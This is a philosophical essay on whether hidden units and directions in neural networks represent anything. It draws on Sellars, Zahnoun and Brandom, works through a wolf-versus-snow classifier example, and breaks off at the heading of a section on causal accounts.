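# Do neural networks represent anything? Content, norms and causes in interpretability research

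## What it means to say that a neural network represents something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Programmers don't write the rules for doing this. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are right often enough. The network's makers can't tell how it works just by reading these weights, so interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside it. They often describe their findings by saying that some part of a network "represents" something, such as a wolf, a square on a game board, or a city.

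Philosophers have long argued about what it means to represent something, mostly in discussions of minds and brains. For neural networks, it is unclear whether saying that a network represents something helps explain what it does or only sets the standard by which people call it right or wrong.

### Activations, directions and the methods for studying them

Each unit takes the outputs of the units in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). This output is the unit's activation. The list of activations for all the units in a layer is called an activation vector, and each input to the network produces one such vector at every layer.

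A layer's list of activations is also a point in a space with one axis per unit, called activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed list of the same length. To score an activation vector along a direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results. Suppose a layer has three units and a picture produces the activations (2, 0, 1). Along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the picture scores 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Along (1, 0, 0), the score is the first unit's activation. So a single unit is a special case of a direction, and most directions mix many units.

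In early work on image classifiers, researchers looked for visual attributes such as redness or vertical edges in single units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this matching of attributes to units broke down as models grew, and that many researchers now look for directions that spread over many units. The linear representation hypothesis makes this idea precise. In the version in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the vector for an input is a sum, e(c₁) + e(c₂) + …, with one vector for each concept that the input involves. A photograph of a wolf on snow would produce something like e(wolf) + e(snow). Several of the field's tools share this assumption, including sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

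The notation makes it easy to miss that a person chose the word "wolf" inside the brackets. The arithmetic supplies only the vectors, and their sum stays the same whatever word that person writes there.

Most of the evidence for claims that a network represents something comes from three methods. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as the presence of snow, from the network's activations. In feature visualisation, they make an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction, then examine it to learn what that unit or direction responds to. In circuit analysis, they look for a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable step of its computation, and test their guess by changing activations and observing the output.

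### The functional and the relational sense

In machine learning, the word "representation" has a broad meaning. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) gives the usual definition as a transformed version of the input data that keeps the information later tasks need. Any hidden layer of a working network fits this definition.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two conceptions that this usage tends to blur. On the functional conception, common in AI research and neuroscience, a representation is a mechanism inside a system that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps the system reach some goal. Patterns of activation qualify easily, and Duede treats the question of whether deep networks represent in this sense as trivial: of course they do. The relational conception comes from the philosophy of scientific models. Here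 a representation stands for a target, because it resembles the target, corresponds to it or denotes it. To keep the two apart, Duede calls a network's internal operations "learned transformations". A network with *l* layers is then a chain of them,

f(x) = θ_l( … θ₂(θ₁(x; W₁); W₂) … ; W_l),

where the first layer transforms the input x using its table of weights W₁, the second transforms the result using W₂, and so on to the end. There are no wolves in the formula.

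Duede grants that a network as a whole is about something, because people read its input and output layers as quantities in the world, such as a player's height in centimetres or points per game. Duede's doubt is about the layers in between. One example is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, roughly the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Its makers saw that activations in the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they needed to support, rather than assume, the claim that the layers have contents of that kind at all.

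The fact that each layer transforms the one before doesn't show that the layers represent the world either. Duede points out that a photograph of a painting of an orchard keeps most of the painting's visual information but is still a photograph of the painting. By the same reasoning, a layer would represent the previous layer and not the world. The analogy is a bit shaky, since someone might well use the photograph to learn about the orchard, and it's not obvious that what something was made from should matter more than how it is used. But it does show that passing information along doesn't settle what a state is about.

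The loosest usage drops even the requirement that a state affect behaviour. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a level of talk on which any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate then represents their excitement. The paper defends this usage because it lets people study the mathematics of hidden layers without first working out a theory of meaning. However, a purely informational notion can't account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their internal states depend on the scene just as tightly as anyone else's. The notion also can't single out one content. A cell in the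 visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, so at this level it plausibly represents all three.

Williams and colleagues suspect that machine learning's loose use of "represent" is not entirely harmless. Researchers presumably choose the word because they assume that activation patterns encode something the network can exploit. That seems right. A hidden layer is a function of the input by construction, so showing this takes no experiment. "This direction represents wolves" is worth publishing because it claims a relation between the direction and wolves, and claims of this kind are the ones in dispute.

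### Vehicle, content and correctness condition

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that represents something, such as a pattern of activations or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle is about. On a map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the layout of the terrain is the content.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature", both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature a part of the network. They also write of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are in the image.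 Elhage and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, usually use "feature" for something like the colour red or a left-facing curve, but sometimes for a direction in activation space.

Confusing content with vehicle matters because the two call for different research. Researchers who ask whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things are asking about content. The vehicle is whatever in the network carries that content, such as a single unit or a direction that cuts across many units. Someone could describe the vehicle in full detail and still be wrong about whether it represents dogs.

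A representation with content has a correctness condition, which is the state of the world in which it counts as right. A map that shows a bridge is right about the bridge if the bridge is there. Without that content, the ink can't be right or wrong. Labeling a unit in an image classifier "snow" isn't quite enough to give it a correctness condition, because the word on its own is neither true nor false. The unit acquires one once its firing counts as something like "there is snow in this picture" and its not firing counts as the denial. It can then make two kinds of error, a false alarm if it fires when there is no snow and a miss if it doesn't fire when there is.

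However, "right" and "wrong" are odd words to use when describing arithmetic. Activations cause other activations, and it's not clear what in that process would set a standard of correctness.

### Sellars's two images

In his 1962 essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars dealt with a much larger version of this difficulty. He described two conceptions of human beings in the world, each of which purports to be complete.

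The manifest image is the framework in which people understand themselves as persons who deliberate, act from habit or on impulse, and answer to reasons. It also contains animals, rivers and stones, but persons are primary. Sellars imagines an earlier "original" image in which everything was a person of some kind, so that a wind that blew down a house had either decided to do it or done it thoughtlessly. People then gradually stopped attributing personal qualities to winds and trees. The manifest image has room for careful induction and statistics, so it isn't naive or pre-scientific in the ordinary sense. By definition, it excludes only reasoning that posits things nobody can perceive to explain the behaviour of things people can perceive.

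The scientific image is what that reasoning has produced. Anyone can notice that litmus paper turns red in acid. A chemist explains the correlation with a theory that relates how objects absorb and emit radiation to their chemical composition. Each science posits its own entities, and Sellars combines them into a single idealised image, in which a human being is a complex physical system.

Sellars's standard example of a clash is a pink ice cube. Pieces of wood that are not themselves ladders can together make a ladder if they have the right shapes and stand in the right relations. Pink doesn't seem to work like that. The cube looks pink down to its smallest region, but the particles of physics have no colour. Sellars concludes that the ice cube of everyday life is the way a system of particles appears to human perceivers, and that science is the better guide to what exists.

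Sellars finds thoughts easier than colours to identify with brain processes. Someone following a chess game in a foreign country by telegraph can know that the players are moving kings and pawns without knowing what the pieces look like, because a piece is a king through its role in the game. Similarly, Sellars holds that the concept of a thought is the concept of an inner state with a role analogous to that of a spoken sentence, whatever the state is made of. Brain processes could therefore be thoughts, and Sellars also compares them with what sophisticated computers can do.

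On Sellars's view, being able to think means being able to measure one's thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence, which connect what one person does think with what anyone ought to think. Regarding someone as a person likewise means placing them in a network of rights and duties. Sellars holds that these standards and duties cannot be reduced to facts, because no set of statements about what *is* the case adds up to an "ought". He says the reduction can be shown to be logically impossible, but he gives only what the essay calls the essential clues to the argument, so the essay relies on this claim more than it proves it.

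Sellars explains norms as shared intentions. A community's basic principles are the most general of these, and have the form "we shall do A in circumstances C". To think such a thought is to rehearse an intention, not to classify or explain something. This lets Sellars unite the manifest and scientific images without reducing persons to particles. The framework of persons doesn't compete with science as a description, so it is "something to be joined to" science. The community's intentions are about actions and circumstances as science describes them.

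For networks, this makes vehicles a matter for science, but content is harder to place. Socio-normative accounts of representation hold that a state has content only if it has a correctness condition, and that correctness exists only where a community holds its members to a standard. On these accounts, no amount of measuring activations will reveal content, because people bring it to the network. But Sellars also left room for a different view. The essay likens the way human beings came to have a picture of the world to the dance of the worker bee, which evolved to correspond to the location of a flower, though bees have no rights or duties. Naturalistic accounts, on which causes, structure or function fix content regardless of who is looking, take cases like this as their model.

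### Van Fraassen's doubt that there are two images

All of this assumes that there are two images to join, but Bas van Fraassen (1999), in *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image*, thinks that neither exists.

The manifest image is supposed to be the world as it appears to people, as a long tradition of systematic philosophy has described it, with nothing unseen posited to explain it. According to van Fraassen, no such image exists, because those philosophers freely posited unseen things, as everyone does. Superstition explains visible events by unseen agents, and van Fraassen considers science a strictly disciplined form of the same habit.

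The scientific image is no more stable than the everyday one. Descartes wanted to describe nature by extension in space and time alone. When that proved too little to predict later states from earlier ones, Newton added dynamic quantities, and physicists have kept revising the list since. Van Fraassen argues that physicists want enough quantities to make predictions, and that philosophers add the claim that the list gives a complete description. Like the everyday image, the scientific one is not perfectly precise. For example, later mathematics offers several ways to define the "exact shape" of a beer glass, such as treating regions as the same if they differ only by a set of points with no volume, and van Fraassen sees no non-arbitrary way to settle the matter for good.

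By his own account, Sellars could not have been speaking from within either the manifest image or the scientific one. An "image" of the world is something posited, so it can't belong to the manifest image, and it is a psychological notion with no place in physics, so it can't belong to the scientific image.

This is a strong attack on the idea of two complete and rival world-pictures. It is less fair to Sellars on persons. Van Fraassen reads him as wanting to displace the manifest image altogether, which fits the ice cube but not the essay's final pages, where Sellars keeps the framework of persons. Van Fraassen also accepts the contrast that matters for networks, since he agrees that talk that involves values, uses and functions doesn't reduce to theoretical description. His point is that scientists use both kinds of talk in the same laboratory, where they name things for what they do without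 any trouble. A researcher who calls a unit a "snow detector" also mixes the two, naming both what triggers the unit and what its job is. It therefore seems safest to use "manifest" and "scientific" as labels for two kinds of claim, one about standards and one about causes, and to expect that a single sentence will often make both.

### A unit with two readings

Duede mentions that a classifier that recognises eagles may be responding only to the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. An invented numerical example makes this problem easy to quantify.

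A network has to tell wolves from dogs in 100 pictures. One of its units fires exactly when a picture contains snow. The network answers "wolf" whenever the unit fires and "dog" whenever it doesn't.

| Pictures | Number | Unit | Errors if it means "wolf" | Errors if it means "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 45 | fires | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf on grass | 5 | silent | 5 | 0 |
| Dog on snow | 5 | fires | 5 | 0 |
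| Dog on grass | 45 | silent | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **10** | **0** |

If the unit represents "wolf", it misses five wolves and raises five false alarms, whereas if it represents "snow", it makes no errors. The unit carries one bit of information about snow and about 0.53 of a bit about wolves, since nine in ten of the pictures that make it fire contain a wolf. Because it carries information about both, information doesn't rule out either reading.

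"Snow" fits the unit's activity perfectly, but so do other readings. If all the snow in the set is white and nothing else on the ground is, "white ground" makes no errors, and neither does "wolf on snow or dog on snow". Worse, if the unit's content is whatever fits best, it will always be whatever makes the unit fire, and no unit can ever misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and any naturalistic account of representation has to deal with it.

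The unit has the same causal effects whether it means "wolf" or "snow". If a researcher forces its activation to zero, the network stops answering "wolf" on exactly 50 pictures, 45 with wolves and five with dogs. Every other measurement on the network is also the same on both readings. The network gives ten wrong answers either way, because its builders meant it to identify wolves. The readings only place the fault differently: the unit itself was wrong ten times if it means "wolf", but if it means "snow", it was correct on every picture and the fault lies in the later step that turns snow into the answer "wolf".

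The "snow" reading does look more useful, since it lets us predict that the unit will fire at an empty snowfield. But the plain regularity "this unit fires when there is snow" supports the same prediction without implying that the unit is *about* anything. A defender of "wolf" can answer that the regularity leaves out why training would have kept such a unit, which is that firing on snow gave the right answer for 90 of every 100 pictures like these. That may be so, but it too looks like a fact about past causes, and one could state it without the word "represents". Deflationists hold that in every such case the causal story is complete and content is a convenient gloss on it. Their opponents have to show what an explanation of the network would lose if it gave the triggers, the effects and the training history but not which of the two readings was correct.

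## Content as a status that a community confers

On a socio-normative account, the wolf classifier's snow-detecting unit represents wolves only if some community holds that people ought to take it to stand for wolves. Defenders of this account therefore wouldn't be surprised that measurements on the classifier don't show whether the unit means "wolf" or "snow".

Zahnoun (2018), in *Explaining the reified notion of representation from a linguistic perspective*, gives a direct version of this view. Zahnoun writes about the brain, but the argument applies to any physical structure, including a layer of activations.

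### From "what" to "who"

Zahnoun suggests that a "who" rather than a "what" may make something a representation. Philosophers usually look for the answer in the thing itself, which works well for other things that people define by their function. A heart is a pump because of how its muscle and valves move blood, and a wooden structure is a chair because of its shape and strength. Zahnoun thinks this approach fails for representations.

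A road sign with a bent arrow represents a bend only if people can look at painted metal and relate to it as something else, in this case a bend they can't see yet. Zahnoun attributes this capacity to persons and denies that brains have it. But the capacity isn't enough. If someone sees a camel in a cloud, the cloud still doesn't represent a camel, because there is no practice in which people ought to see it that way. There is such a practice for road signs, so a driver who takes the arrow for an archery advertisement has made a mistake that other drivers can point out.

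In Zahnoun's words, a thing becomes a representation "when we ought to see it as standing for something else". This "ought" is social, and it settles both that the thing represents and what it represents. Content is still a matter of objective fact, not private opinion. A road sign stands for a bend much as a certain piece of paper is worth ten euros, and it does so even when a driver fails to notice it.

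The account is attractive partly because it makes error easy to understand. If a community's norms fix a state's content, the disjunction problem doesn't arise, because what triggers the state doesn't determine what it represents. A bend sign on a straight road is wrong, whatever caused the road crew to put it there.

The drawback is that no physical structure has content through its own properties. Zahnoun holds that ink marks are true or false because of how people relate to them, and not as a property they have alongside their colour and shape. He also thinks the verb "represent" is misleading, because only persons perform acts of representing. Hearts pump and livers filter blood, but nothing in a brain performs such an act. A companion paper, *The socio-normative nature of representation* (2020), describes representation as a three-way relation that involves physical objects but does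 not reduce to them. The other two parts of the relation are presumably what the object stands for and the people who ought to see it that way.

Zahnoun defends this negative claim mostly by challenging others to give a clear example that would make it intelligible how a physical thing could carry content just by being the way it is. He knows of none. But the clear examples of representations are words, signs and maps, which communities made to represent things, so it's not surprising that they depend on communities. Someone who thinks that brains or networks represent in some other way can accept these examples without giving up that view. Zahnoun replies that inner representations have to resemble the ordinary kind closely enough to deserve the name, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and William Ramsey agree. That seems a fair demand, and it means that anyone who calls a direction in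 activation space a representation has to show that the resemblance is close enough.

### A note on a door

Zahnoun also argues from Sellars's two images, though he defines them a little differently. In his version, the manifest image is the world as it is for a community of persons, and the scientific image is the world as it is regardless of them. In the manifest image, a note on a door means that someone will be back in five minutes. In the scientific image, it is lines of black ink on paper. Coins, chess pieces and baseballs also lose their identity when someone looks at them only as physical objects.

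A state that carries content and also acts as a cause in a scientific explanation would have to belong to both of Sellars's images at once, which Zahnoun calls a category mistake. Sellars considered joining the two images into a single "stereoscopic" view one of philosophy's great tasks, and Zahnoun complains that cognitive scientists treat the task as finished whenever they posit such a state. He allows that science might one day explain how meaningful signs came to exist, but he rejects using their meaning as a cause.

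How well this argument works depends on how much the scientific image leaves out. If the image contains only physics, it leaves out hearts as pumps as well as the note, because physics has no concept of a pump. But Zahnoun accepts that a naturalistic account can explain what makes a heart a pump. His scientific image must therefore include functions, and a naturalist will say that representing is another function. So the contrast between the images isn't enough without the earlier claim that representing is unlike pumping.

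### Sellars's robot

In *Being and Being Known* (1960), Sellars distinguished two ways a mind can match the world, signifying and picturing. Words and thoughts signify through their roles in a language with rules. Picturing, which Sellars himself treated as a subject for science, is a causal and structural match between the states of a system and its surroundings, a bit like the match between a map and the terrain.

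According to Sellars, someone who tells an English speaker that "'grün' means green" is saying that "grün" has the role in German that "green" has in English. Rules make up that role: when to say the word on seeing something, what to infer from it, and what to do as a result. Statements about meaning therefore classify words by their roles and do not report a relation between words and the world, although this one seems to connect a German word with a colour.

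Sellars explained picturing by imagining a robot, in a passage that *A cybernetic theory of persons* (Sachs, 2022) quotes at length. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation and picks up the reflections, which carry the structure of its surroundings and of its own body. It records its "observations" on a tape and adds "inferences" from them. It then guides its "conduct" by applying wired-in "resolutions" to its circumstances. The quotation marks are Sellars's. As the robot wanders, its tape comes to hold a better and better picture of the world, and an engineer could describe the whole process in electronic and mechanical terms.

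The tape pictures the world only as part of this process. Sachs explains the point with a vinyl record, whose grooves match the structure of the music. Someone who had the record but didn't know how records are made and played couldn't explain why the grooves have their shape. Sachs fills in the details of the process from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control by feedback, in which a system adjusts itself using the difference between what happened and what should have happened. Sellars mentions cybernetics near the end of the essay, but much of the detail about feedback is Sachs's reconstruction.

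According to Sachs, the robot's states also have meaning to the extent that people can write a translation manual for them. The translators first notice what the robot responds to in the surroundings they share. They then sort its states by causal role and compare these roles with those of their own concepts. Suppose one pattern appears on the tape whenever there is a wall ahead, and makes the robot turn. The translators may translate it as "wall ahead", and a good translation will help them cooperate with the robot.

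Researchers who label hidden units do something similar. They find out what triggers a unit and how it affects the output, then choose an English word for it. In Sellars's terms, the unit may have been part of a picture before anyone labeled it, and the word is an entry in a manual that people are still writing.

For Sellars, picturing doesn't give the unit a correctness condition independently of a community. *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’* (Sachs, 2018) quotes a later passage in which he says that pictures can be more or less adequate, and that the objects in a picture must have brought it about. But he adds that to think of a picture as correct or incorrect is to hold the regularities behind it to "rules of criticism", which are rules about how things ought to be, such as the rule that a clock ought to show the right time. The causal requirement doesn't settle the content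 of the snow unit either, because snow, white ground and the wolves that people photographed on it all help cause it to fire.

### Commitments and entitlements

The philosopher Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, has developed a general theory of content that falls on the normative side of this contrast. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018) begins with things that respond differently to different conditions. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, so in a sense it classifies them. Brandom doesn't want to say that iron has concepts, so he asks what more a concept needs.

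Brandom distinguishes terms that describe things from mere labels, from which nothing follows. If you had a wand that lit up when you pointed it at anything "grivey", you might find that loudspeakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey, and that microphones, window shades and dogs are not. You could then apply the word without error, but it would be a mere label, and you would have no idea what you were finding out about these things. Red, yellow and green stickers on boxes in an attic are also mere labels until you learn that the owner wants to throw out the red boxes, keep the green ones and look through the yellow ones again, at which point the stickers describe the boxes.

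A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things is in the same position as the person with the wand. It doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that they can't be green all over. People can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they can from a photocell that reacts to red light, but no one has told them so in either case.

On Brandom's view, a person who tells someone something takes on a commitment. If Ana says that the berry in her hand is a ripe raspberry, she commits herself to the claim that it is a fruit. A good look at the berry may entitle her to say it is a ripe raspberry, and saying so rules out that it is hard and green. People who understand her keep track of these commitments, entitlements and incompatibilities. If she then says that the berry isn't ripe yet, they can point out that she has to give up one of the two claims. The content of what she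 said consists in what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. These are facts about what Ana ought to accept, and she may well not accept all of it.

This standard is hard for hidden units to meet. Brandom says that a response doesn't become a description just because a system learned it, even if the system can also learn to detect arbitrary combinations of simpler features, which he calls mastery of "compound labels". Detecting such combinations is close to the textbook account of what a hidden unit does. Brandom doesn't object to people calling such labels concepts, as long as they don't also credit the labels with the consequences that belong to descriptions. He mentions parts of brains and some computer programs as candidates.

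But a hidden unit does have consequences of a kind. When the snow unit fires, the network outputs "wolf". On Brandom's view, this is only an effect, like rust weakening a bridge, until somebody applies a standard that makes it a bad inference. Similarly, the attic stickers became descriptions because of what the owner wanted people to do with the boxes.

### Who sets the standard for a hidden unit

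Several groups could set the standard for the snow unit. The people who built the wolf classifier set a standard for its output by collecting the pictures, labeling each one "wolf" or "dog" and training the network to match the labels. They set no standard for the snow unit, and may not have known it existed. English speakers set the standard for the word "snow", but that standard doesn't apply to any unit. The remaining candidates are the researchers who examine the inside of the network and name its parts.

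Researchers argue about labels and withdraw them. But if their naming gives a unit its content, it's hard to see how a label could be wrong, since parents can't be wrong about their baby's name. A car's fuel gauge suggests one explanation. The needle stands for the amount of fuel because the manufacturer decided that it does. If a mechanic wires it to the oil tank by mistake, it still stands for fuel, but it is now a very bad gauge. Similarly, if a laboratory declared that the snow unit stands for wolves, the unit would misrepresent ten of the hundred pictures. The researchers would then have good reason to choose another label, because they had picked a poor instrument for indicating wolves, not because they had made a false claim about what the unit meant before they named it.

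Most researchers would describe their work differently. Suppose one group labels the unit "snow" and another labels it "white ground". Both would expect pictures of white sand to show which label was right. On the fuel-gauge story, though, each group has set up its own convention, and the pictures show only which convention is more reliable.

Zahnoun's account allows a better reply because it makes content depend on what people *ought* to see the unit as standing for, and a group can be wrong about that. Interpretability researchers have norms for labelling, such as that a label should predict what the unit does on new inputs. If the unit fires at white sand, then by these norms researchers ought not to label it "snow", even if they all do, so the label can be wrong in the ordinary sense.

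This reply is open to a naturalist objection. If the norm is to label a unit by what predicts its behaviour, then the facts that decide between "snow" and "white ground" are all facts about the unit. The community contributes only the decision to care about those facts. A naturalist could accept this and point out that chemists also decided to sort elements by their number of protons, but that decision did not determine how many protons any atom has.

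Still, the community contributes something that has no parallel in chemistry. Chemists use the proton norm to classify gold, but nobody thinks that a lump of gold can be wrong. A norm of treating the unit's firing as if it asserted "there is snow here" creates a standard that the unit can fail to meet. Someone who rejects the socio-normative account has to find that standard in the unit's causes or history. Brandom would instead apply it to what researchers say about the unit. A researcher who says "this unit fires when there is snow" makes a claim and takes on commitments, which are challenged if the unit doesn't fire at a picture of a snowfield. On this reading, the unit responds to snow as a photocell responds to light, and can't itself be correct or incorrect.

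### Language models that give reasons

Some philosophers have asked whether a whole language model can do what the parrot can't. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as the best account of what a model's words mean. The usual alternative, distributional semantics, explains a word's meaning by the contexts it appears in. Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory suits language models because it doesn't start from intentions or consciousness, so one can apply it without first deciding whether a model has a mind. Their reason for rejecting theories that define meaning by truth conditions is weaker. They say such theories would make a model's sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive, but a sceptic would accept that result.

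They also see a role for norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rank a model's answers. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair of answers, the training procedure tries to make the following quantity small:

−ln σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) ),

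where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the other, the quantity is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the quantity is about 2.13. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

This method brings a community's judgements into the model and shows that people hold its output to a standard. It does not show whether the model takes on commitments of its own. A trainer could also reward a parrot for squawking at the right moment without the parrot committing itself to anything.

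Here a language model has a much better case than the parrot. If asked what follows from something's being red, it will say that the thing is coloured and can't be green all over. It can give grounds for a claim, and withdraw the claim when someone shows that it conflicts with another. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that this kind of ability is enough, because a system belongs in the "space of reasons" if it can ask others for their reasons and offer its own. Marchettoni also argues that the extreme complexity of deep networks doesn't rule this out. That seems right, since people accept each other's reasons even though nobody understands in detail how a human brain works.

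The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is more cautious. Arai and Tsugawa quote him as saying that a model "has no notion of truth or falsehood" because it can't use these concepts as people do. Some readers took this to mean that language models are just next-word predictors. Shanahan rejected that reading in a later note, explaining that he was concerned with how people use and misuse words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and not with what models ultimately are.

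Marchettoni and Shanahan may disagree less than they seem to. Both care about what a system can do in a shared practice, and that practice can change. Responsibility remains in dispute. Brandom describes making a claim as a way for speakers to make themselves responsible, and it isn't obvious whether someone who corrects a model is holding it responsible or just getting a better answer out of it.

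Neither outcome would settle what a hidden unit represents. People give and ask for reasons without their neurons doing so. Likewise, a model wouldn't make commitments with its activations just because it made real ones with its sentences. Arai and Tsugawa's paper shows how far apart the two topics are. They argue that language models generate meaning without representing the external world, but also write that the architecture allows a model "to represent syntactic structures", in the loose sense common in machine learning. The only real connection is that a model that counted as a member of the community could help decide how people and models ought to label hidden units, including its own.

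### Animals without a community

The most familiar objection to the socio-normative account is that animals seem to represent things, even though they have no institution that tells them how they ought to interpret their representations. In a 1948 paper, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued from experiments with rats in mazes that reward-driven associations can't explain everything the rats learn. He concluded that animals have something like a map of their surroundings, which they test and revise. Sellars came to hold a similar view, and wrote of "animal representational systems", by which an organism constructs maps of itself in its environment and locates itself on them.

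Sachs gives the example of a little brown bat that fails to catch a fleeing mosquito. The bat has made a mistake in a broad sense, but it hasn't broken any social rule, because bats have none. A person who calls an alligator a crocodile has misused a word, and others can correct them.

One reply is that the bat makes a mistake only by the standards of the people observing it. Sachs says that animals can't regard themselves as subject to rules of criticism, so only people regard them that way, though natural selection explains why these rules fit. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) also resist the idea of norms without a society, drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Such arguments respond to the worry that any stretch of behaviour fits many rules. A bat that strikes at a pebble may be following the rule "catch insects" badly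 or the rule "catch small moving things" well, and nothing in its behaviour determines which. This is the disjunction problem again, and on a social view only a practice of correction can solve it.

Other philosophers accept that there is more than one kind of norm. Sachs reports that Johanna Seibt distinguishes the "low-grade" normativity of biological functions from the "high-grade" normativity of people who keep track of one another's commitments. Sachs prefers Joseph Rouse's view that language adds a new dimension of normativity, because talk of grades suggests that speakers only have more of the same normativity that bats have. Danón's *Animal Normativity* separates a primitive normativity from full thoughts about what one ought to do, and considers what evidence would show that an animal has one or the other. Pelland's *Norms from Nature* (2019) looks to biological functions for standards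 that don't depend on a community.

Zahnoun's claim that only observers supply the standard is hard to believe in the bat's case, because a bat that keeps missing mosquitoes will starve, whatever anybody thinks of its performance. But the case doesn't refute him, because starving shows only that the bat failed. A naturalistic account still has to justify saying that some state of the bat was *wrong about* where the mosquito was.

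The bat example is less of a problem for a socio-normative account that covers only artificial networks. Getting a picture wrong doesn't harm a wolf classifier the way failing to detect mosquitoes harms a bat. The classifier's success depends on the labels people gave the pictures, and with different labels the same wrong answer would have been correct. So someone could accept that bats represent mosquitoes without a community's help and still think that classifiers represent things only by human standards.

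### Norms that already need representing

Zahnoun's account may also be circular. It says the bent arrow stands for a bend only if drivers ought to see it as one. But to see it as a bend, a driver must already be able to think about bends. If thoughts about bends are themselves representations, then on this account they have their content only because some community holds that people ought to take them in a certain way. The members of that community would need thoughts to hold that norm, and the same problem would arise for those thoughts.

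Zahnoun avoids the regress by denying that the thought is a representation in this sense. A person who thinks of a bend is doing something, and Zahnoun believes grammar misleads us when we turn "she is thinking" into "she has a thought", as if there were an object in her head that needed a meaning. If there is no such object, the regress can't start. However, Zahnoun himself says that the capacity to relate to one thing as another needs explaining and can't serve as the explanation. This leaves a rather large gap in his account, because the capacity to deal with absent things is most of what people wanted a theory of representation to explain.

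Salay (2019), in *Learning How to Represent*, tries to explain part of how a community could start using signs. Salay argues that a system can become a user of representations with only simple associative learning and an architecture that lets it build new abilities on old ones. If so, the first members of a community wouldn't need contentful inner states to start using signs. They would need only habits that grow more complicated as others respond to them.

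Sellars has a similar answer. His essay *Language, Rules, and Behavior* (c. 1950) contrasts behaviour "tied" to the environment by learned habit with the free use of symbols under rules. According to Sachs, Sellars thought that some events inside the organism must play both roles. Without them, talk about bends in the road would never connect with seeing the road or turning the wheel. A child can therefore pick up the habits under correction from adults who already have the norms, and later come to follow the rules as rules.

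These replies probably stop the regress, but they rely more and more on inner states that respond to the world and guide behaviour before any norm applies to them. Sellars accepted this and called it picturing. It is harder for Zahnoun to accept, because if he allows states that track a bend when it is out of sight, a naturalist will say that he has accepted representations without using the word.

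### States that nobody has labelled

The snow unit makes the network answer "wolf" on the same 50 pictures before and after a researcher labels it. If the unit represents nothing until it has a label, then whether it represents anything seems to make no difference to what the network does.

Zahnoun can agree with all of this. A metal disc weighs the same before and after the mint declares it a coin, and a vending machine that checks only size and weight would accept it either way. That does not make being money a physical property of the disc. By the same reasoning, the unit's work was causal from the start, and the label adds a status that affects the people who use the unit but not its activations.

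The objection has more force when researchers say they discovered a unit's meaning, as they usually do, rather than gave it one. Scholars can recover the meaning of an old tablet in an unknown script because its writers belonged to a community with rules for using the signs. But the snow unit's weights came from a training procedure, and nobody had used its activations as signs before researchers studied it.

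A language model is arguably closer to the tablet than an image classifier is, because people wrote the text it learned from. They followed norms about what words mean, and the model's activations reflect those norms in detail. But the norms apply to words, not to directions in activation space. French geography and English usage explain much of why a direction responds to the word "Paris", but no English speaker has ever been obliged to take that direction as standing for Paris.

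Sellars's distinction accounts for discovery more easily than Zahnoun's view does. The researcher who labels the snow unit may have discovered part of a picture, since the match between its firing and snow in the images existed before anyone noticed it. By calling it "snow", the researcher then places the unit in a translation manual. Sellars can't easily give a reason to say that the unlabelled unit was right about the snow and not merely correlated with it. He would need to show that the training that produced the unit can serve as a rule of criticism, although nobody wrote such a rule for the unit.

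## Content as fixed by causes, training and use

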